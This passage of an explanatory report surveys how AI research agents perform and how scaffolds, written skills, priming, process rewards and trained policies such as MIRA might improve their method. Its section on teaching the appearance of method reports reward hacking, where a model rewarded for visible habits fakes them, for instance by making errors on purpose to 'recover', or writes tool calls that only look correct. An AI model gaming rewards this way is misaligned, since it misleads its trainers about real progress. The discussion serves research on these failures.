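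On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proofs a computer could check.

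These results are strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence about method, because a finished proof doesn't show how many bad ideas came before it. The model made no progress on about nine problems in ten, and OpenAI lost only computing time on those failures.

### How an external check makes up for poor method

Both sets of results make sense if repeated attempts and a reliable check can make up for poor method. If 2 per cent of attempts are correct, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one correct proof, which a proof checker can then identify.

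The check has to be very good, though. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are correct, and the check accepts every correct attempt and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ = 0.02 of being correct and the check accepts one wrong attempt in a thousand, about 95 per cent of accepted attempts are correct. If the check accepts one wrong attempt in ten, only 17 per cent are. Making more attempts doesn't improve this figure, because false results increase at the same rate as true ones.

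The usual checks on empirical research are much weaker than a proof checker. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that a conference accepts. Laboratory experiments are better checks but take much longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that agents make ideas easy to produce, but testing them remains slow and expensive, since cells need time to grow no matter how quickly an agent works.

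A researcher also has to design the check. A proof checker exists before anyone attempts the proof, but a researcher designs the baseline or experiment as part of the project, and may design it badly if their method is poor. For example, the baseline that was 95 per cent too low was useless as a check.

### Evidence that fits this explanation poorly

Models are getting better at work that no program can score, so external checks don't explain all of their progress. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the best models' performance as "clearly below the bar" a year ago and "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. However, METR's staff considered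 none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The improvement, which started from a low level, may come from general ability that models acquired on checkable tasks. In that case, the lack of a check slows progress but doesn't prevent it.

OpenAI's figures fit the explanation poorly in another way. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users, even though code should be easier to test than a judgement about whether a training run is healthy. The coding tasks may have been much harder, which would mean that a good check can't make up for attempts that are nearly always wrong.

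Some good results also came from very few attempts. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Google DeepMind reports that neither of the two drugs he chose worked on human liver cells, while two of the three chosen by its agent Co-Scientist did. Laboratory tests showed which drugs worked, but the agent proposed only three, so its success can't be the result of many tries. This is a single case, selected by the company that built the agent, so it shows that an agent's proposals can be good but not how often they are.

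The check also doesn't have to be a computer program. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came without computer-checkable proofs. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which solved six of the ten unpublished problems in February's First Proof challenge, uses a language model to look for flaws in each proof and send it back for revision. Proofs may suit this kind of check because they contain everything a reader needs to verify them, whereas a paper about an experiment can leave out how the researchers chose the data.

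The six-day trial shows that a check is not enough if the solver doesn't act on it. The reviewing agent rejected every draft, which in principle was the signal the agents needed. But many tries help only if a rejection leads to a different attempt, and these agents kept submitting versions of the same one. (Both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the reviewing agent would have accepted a good one.)

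### Method, knowledge, time and context

Agents may also fail at research because they lack knowledge of the field, run out of time or lose track of earlier work. The studies differ in how well they rule out these causes.

*FrontierPhysics* gives the most direct evidence about knowledge. Experts labelled the failures in all 168 attempts by the best agents. The main weakness was a lack of rigour, such as checking a result in a circular way, followed by a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in physics knowledge and mistakes in execution mattered less. But intuition may itself be a kind of knowledge. Google DeepMind says models lack the tacit knowledge that scientists build up over years of practice and seldom write down. One of Trehan and Chopra's agents chose a setting far too large for a six-hour computing limit, a mistake an experienced researcher would have avoided without a better method. Giving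 agents such know-how as written instructions would help to separate the effects of knowledge from those of method.

The six-day trial provides better evidence about the effect of time. Both Claude agents stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. When the researchers gave them an extra day, the personas agent tried one new method, which failed, and neither paper reached the standard. These agents had enough time, though they may have misjudged how much they could do with it. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent's case is less clear because it spent all its credits in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly. *Into the Unknown* also found that longer runs did not necessarily produce better papers, but this evidence is weaker because harder projects may take longer.

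None of the studies separates poor method from lost context very well. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them, possibly because the rules had dropped out of the text the model was working from. A fault in the scaffold also reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset lost some context. The two agents' papers had similar failings, so the resets probably weren't the main cause, but the projects were too different for a proper comparison.

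METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task, even though it did well on hard software tasks. To help find the cause of such choices, testers could stop an agent soon after it commits to a weak approach, then give a fresh copy of the model the experimental results and remaining budget, but not the drafts or earlier reasoning. If the copy found a better approach, the accumulated context would be at least partly to blame. If it chose the same one, the fault would more likely lie in the model's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could start fresh copies of themselves at any time and routinely used them for other work, but rarely used them to start over.

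## Improving method with scaffolds and training

Agents in long projects often lost track of what they had found or failed to act on it. One remedy is a scaffold that makes the agent keep a record. In July 2026, Takahara and Mizoguchi released one such scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*.

### Making an agent record its hypotheses

An agent using the protocol runs simulations and writes code as usual, but it also enters each hypothesis in a registry. An entry contains the hypothesis, a prediction that would test it, and the probability the agent gives it. When the agent has a relevant result, it attaches the result to the hypothesis, says whether the two agree, and gives a new probability with its reasons. The registry enforces these rules:

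- The probability changes only when the agent attaches evidence and certifies that the evidence is trustworthy.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but must give a reason.
- The agent can refine or merge hypotheses only if they have evidence attached or have already reached a verdict.
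- The agent can't delete or overwrite anything in the log.

In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.35, attached a result that lowered it to 0.16, and marked the hypothesis as refuted. The agent estimated the new probability itself, without using a formula.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about crystals. The agent had to find out which crystal structure a fixed simulation model favours for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. They ran GPT-5.5 three times with the protocol and three times as a planning-style agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and plans again. The planning-style agent spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent followed new evidence with a belief update 78 per cent of the time.

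This comparison provides little evidence about which agent reasoned better. With the protocol, an update counted whenever the agent attached evidence and changed the number. The planning-style agent had no number to change, so an update counted only if it wrote out a change of mind and a labelling model found it. The researchers also didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

In one task in the registry, the agent gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing, then lowered a refined version from 0.58 to 0.18. However, it never overturned a hypothesis that started above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the agent may not have tested these severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so the threshold alone gave the agent little reason to test them.

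The protocol also depends on the agent using it. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled them all. GPT-4.1 proposed an average of 4.0, and in one run it carried out the calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis. This fits the small effect of scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues estimated. Because the agent currently certifies its own evidence, Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a program or a separate auditing agent check it.

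### Written skills

The protocol is meant for any research question, whereas a skill covers one kind of task. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material, which the agent can open when it needs them.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert-written skills help on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, chemistry and software. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised average success from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

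The average probably overstates how much skills help on ordinary work, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills supply knowledge as well as method. The skills that produced the largest gains often contained working scripts, reliable data sources and the file formats that the checking program required. If an agent fails because it doesn't know the right file format, a skill can fix that without making the agent more methodical.

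Shorter skill documents helped more than exhaustive ones. Compact documents raised success by 19.0 points, standard-length ones by 21.5, detailed ones by 14.5 and comprehensive ones by 0.7. These figures come from different tasks, so the longest documents may have helped less because their tasks were harder to help with.

Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or only 4 of 54 attempts, so chance could explain it. Still, the traces show plausible ways a skill could do harm. Some skills prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would do, and others replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by default.

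Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In three of the combinations, the agent first wrote skills for the task and then solved it using only those, and success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower. The solving agent sometimes never found the skill files, writing them took effort away from the task, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. Instructions drawn from successful traces had helped strong models, so the source of the advice seems to matter.

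In practice, an agent also has to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 SkillsBench tasks and compared agents that had orders to load the expert-written skills with agents that could decide for themselves. Performance dropped substantially when the choice was left to the agent and when irrelevant skills lay among the useful ones. (SkillsBench's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

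### Habits that help a model learn

Training can build some of this structure into the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors that a model already shows at least occasionally, so its effect may depend on which behaviors the model starts with. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a game like the 24 game but with a target that varies. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

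Researchers trained two three-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, which still seldom backtracked.

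To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits, a step they call priming. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Priming on examples with the working left blank, or on filler text of the same length as the worked examples, left Llama at about 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone did not help.

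Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as examples with right ones. An example can show the model how to go back after finding that 8 × 35 is too high and try something else, even if the final number is wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewards only correct answers, so the model can learn which uses of backtracking succeed. In the models primed with all four habits, this stage strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

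The priming examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of web pages rich in the four habits, rewritten as questions with worked answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama again did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on pages with few of the habits improved little. Llama can therefore learn the habits from other material, although the test was still Countdown.

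In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) found much the same in agents that search the web. The four habits were checking information across sources, judging how reliable a source is, changing the search in response to results, and recovering from errors. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three web benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

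| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Random traces from a stronger model | 18.4 |
| Traces with correct answers | 20.0 |
| Traces with all four habits and correct answers | 23.6 |
| Traces with all four habits and wrong answers | 23.5 |

The primed model's gain may have come partly from learning to search for longer, and not only from the habits. Traces chosen for correct answers averaged 3.9 steps, while traces with all four habits averaged 5.9 when the answer was correct and 7.6 when it was wrong.

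Backtracking can help a model reason, but more of it is not always better. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to generate examples with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound step. They trained small models on these examples and then used reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

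| Puzzle | No wrong turns | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D (finding the rule that changes a row of cells) | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Countdown | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Sudoku | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |

The best number of wrong turns to include in the training examples rose with the difficulty of the puzzle. A smaller Qwen model solved 28.9 per cent of Sudoku puzzles when its training began with examples containing five wrong turns, but none when the examples contained one or ten. Examples in the right format could help later training even when their content was incorrect, so they may partly teach the model how to lay out its working.

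Letting a model backtrack may not help. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) allowed models to undo moves in spatial puzzles. GPT-OSS-120B then finished more puzzles but solved fewer correctly, and its accuracy fell by 5.8 points. The models that improved were mostly weak ones that backtracked heavily and sometimes found a solution by chance.

### Scoring each step

Priming shows a model good habits but gives no feedback on the model's own steps, which a process reward provides. Suppose a model has to find the mass of a caffeine molecule, and it chooses a chemistry program but enters the wrong structure. An outcome reward marks the whole attempt as a failure, whereas a process reward can mark the choice of program as right and the entry as wrong.

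Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Sci-PRM, a process reward model with eight billion parameters for scientific problems that need tools. It reads the question and the working so far, then scores the latest step between 0 and 1. For steps that use a tool, the score should reflect whether the tool was suitable and whether the model being scored called it correctly and interpreted the result properly.

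Training such a scorer requires many labelled steps. The researchers collected 17,818 traces with 86,314 steps from stronger models and labelled them automatically. They first ran every tool call, and marked the step as bad if the code crashed or the search returned nothing. From each remaining step, they had a model continue to the end $K$ times, and marked the step as good only if enough of the continuations reached the known answer:

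$$\frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{K} \ge \gamma$$

With eight continuations and a threshold $\gamma$ of one half, a step would need at least four successes. A judge model also assessed the choice and use of tools.

These labels still depend heavily on final answers. A sound first step on a problem the model can't finish would count as bad, and a mistake the model usually corrects later could count as good. Process rewards of this kind therefore only partly correct the weakness of outcome rewards.

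The scores have two uses. One is to choose among several attempts at the same question. Zhao and colleagues add up the scores, $f_t$, of an attempt's $T$ steps and subtract a penalty, $\lambda$, for each step:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t - \lambda T$$

Adding up step scores can favour long attempts. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, three steps scoring 0.9 each would total 2.4, while six steps scoring 0.6 each would total 3.0 and rank higher. Averaging the scores would avoid this.

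The other use of step scores is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where they can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when every attempt fails. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in per cent. The answer-only scorer is a model trained on the same data to judge only the final result.

| Test | One attempt | Majority vote among eight | Attempt chosen by Sci-PRM | After training with answer-only scorer | After training with Sci-PRM |
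|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioProBench (laboratory procedures) | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

Choosing answers by step scores beat a majority vote by only about two points. Training with the scores helped more, but by far the largest gain was on Mol-Instructions, which was also a source of Sci-PRM's training data. The researchers used separate test questions, so the gain isn't simple memorisation, but it is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

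Sci-PRM also judges tool use only moderately well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.56 for steps with tool calls, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.83 for other steps. It was better at spotting invented scientific papers, with 75 per cent accuracy compared with 62 for the next best model. Its main advantage is speed. On one set of tool-using steps, running the tools took an average of 283 seconds per question and gave 86 per cent accuracy, while Sci-PRM took less than a second and was 76 per cent accurate.

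### Learning what to investigate next

A step score helps little in deciding whether to abandon a line of research, because the benefit may appear only several experiments later. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this kind of decision. Their system, MIRA, splits research between an outer policy and an executor. The policy reads a selection of the evidence so far and either stops or writes a work order with the next objective, an approach and criteria for success. The executor starts with a fresh context, carries out the work order and saves its results for the next decision.

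During the research, the system can see a cheap measure of quality, called the proxy. The reward for a decision is how much it improves on the best proxy score so far. If $b_t$ is the best score after decision $t$ and $T$ is the last decision, the reward, $r_t$, and the total still to come, $G_t$, are

$$r_t = b_t - b_{t-1}, \qquad G_t = b_T - b_{t-1}$$

Suppose the best score starts at 0.50. The first investigation fails but rules out an idea, and the second raises the score to 0.70. The first decision earns no reward itself, but the total reward from that point on is 0.20. The researchers also train the model to predict this total before each decision. If it had predicted only 0.10, the result was better than expected, and training makes decisions like these more likely. This training changes the outer policy but not the executor.

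Samanta and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and tested it in four environments. For the final results, they used separate measures that the system had no access to while it worked. The last column gives results for a single policy trained on the first three environments together.

| Environment and measure | Untrained | Trained on this environment | Trained on the first three |
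|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a formula that fits data (solved, of 100) | 50 | 60 | 63 |
| Finding the laws of a simulated world (quality score) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Improving a neural network's design (wins over untrained, of 100) | – | 58 | 55 |
| Finding causes in data, called BNLearn (solved, of 100) | 76 | 48 | 84 |

The policy trained on three environments did better than the untrained one in all four, but with 100 attempts each, several of the differences are small enough to be chance. The most interesting improvement was on BNLearn, where the policy had no practice making decisions. However, the model had already learned to forecast progress on BNLearn tasks, so they weren't entirely new to it.

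Training on BNLearn alone made the system much worse. Rewarding actual success also lowered the number solved, to 56, so a misleading proxy can't be the whole reason. A version with separate models for forecasting and deciding solved 84 after training on the proxy, so the problem may be having one model do both.

The researchers gave a judge model 400 pairs of traces, each with one from the trained policy and one from the untrained policy, without saying which was which. With training, the share of traces with a test that could distinguish competing ideas rose from 16.8 to 28.0 per cent, and the share that kept trying small variations on an unproductive idea fell from 33.5 to 18.8 per cent. Once it had the results, the judge rated the trained policy's contribution as stronger in 203 pairs and the untrained policy's in 131, with 66 tied or unclear.

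This is a change toward better method, but it doesn't show that the new habits caused the better results, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge. They also report cases where the trained policy made a large change when gradual refinement would have worked better. Nearly three-quarters of the policy's traces still contained no test that distinguished between competing ideas.

### Teaching the appearance of method

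If the shop paid Tom a bonus for every check he recorded, he could earn it by rerunning the program after each rewrite, as he already did. Rewarding a model for visible signs of method may likewise teach it to produce those signs without working more methodically.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for each of their four habits that appeared in the trace. The share of traces that checked information across sources rose from 28 to 67 per cent, and the share that recovered from errors rose from 40 to 87 per cent. But the model scored 7.8 per cent on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, compared with 16.3 per cent when it was rewarded only for correct answers. A different table in the paper gives 11.7 per cent instead of 16.3, which is still higher than 7.8. On another, very difficult benchmark, the two training methods gave about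 the same score.

The size of the bonus probably made things worse. Before training, the model answered about 8 per cent of the benchmark questions correctly, so it could get far more reward from the 0.4 bonus for displaying all four habits than from trying to answer correctly. Recovering from errors is also easy to fake, since a model can make an error on purpose and then correct it. This result comes from one small model and one bonus size, and a smaller bonus might do less damage.

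Training on examples can also teach a model only the appearance of reasoning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained to imitate reasoning produced uninformative or incorrect steps, which harmed later reinforcement learning. Priming avoided this problem in the studies of Countdown and web search, perhaps because the later training rewarded only correct answers and so did not reinforce unhelpful habits.

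A model can also keep checking its results after it stops writing that it is doing so. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing that a result was too high and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still rejecting wrong results, but a count of checking phrases would have shown a decline in verification. Behavioral Lift has the same limitation because it depends on what a judge can see in the trace.

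One safeguard is to reward what an action achieves. Samanta and colleagues' policy is rewarded for the results of the investigation, so it gets no reward for a work order that merely sounds scientific. But the reward is still a proxy, which a system might improve without making real progress. Their separate final measure guards against mistaking a better proxy score for real progress.

Another safeguard is to check that the action happened and worked. Zhao and colleagues did this by running the code and searches when they labelled steps. But Sci-PRM scores tool calls without running them, and it is much less reliable on those steps. A model in training could therefore learn to write calls that only look correct. Running a random sample of the calls would catch some of this with much less work than running them all.

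Tests on unfamiliar problems also help, because a habit that exists only for show is unlikely to improve results on a new kind of task. Samanta and colleagues propose using environments that appeared in neither part of the model's training. Altering the evidence, as in the test with Mara's database, would show whether an agent using the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol changes its next experiment or only the number in the registry.

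### Gains, transfer and cost

| Approach | Gain on the tasks it was meant for | Transfer to other tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | A clear record of beliefs, with no measured gain in accuracy | Used on three questions in one field | Extra tool calls |
| Skills | 17 points on average | Helps many models, but only with the kind of task it describes | Experts' time |
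| Priming, then reinforcement learning | About 30 points for Llama on Countdown | Similar results in web search, with new examples | Examples from a stronger model, and training |
| Sci-PRM | About 2 points over voting, and 1 to 14 over an answer-only scorer in training | Tested only in related sciences | Tens of thousands of labelled steps |
| MIRA with a trained policy | 10 more problems in 100 when finding formulas | 8 more in 100 on BNLearn | About 4 billion tokens of input for four training runs |

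These gains come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which approach is best. A skill is the easiest to try, since it needs no training and an expert can correct it in minutes, but someone must already know the right procedure. Training a policy makes more sense when nobody can write the procedure down and progress can be measured automatically.

Some apparent improvements in method come from the model simply doing more work. Before any training, the MIRA scaffold raised GPT-5.5's average score on 30 difficult proof problems from 67.1 to 100 per cent. Without MIRA, the model stopped much earlier. When Samanta and colleagues made it continue until it had written as much as it did with MIRA, most of the gap closed. The remaining gap came mainly from four problems, on which the model with MIRA more often returned to earlier evidence and tried a different line of proof.
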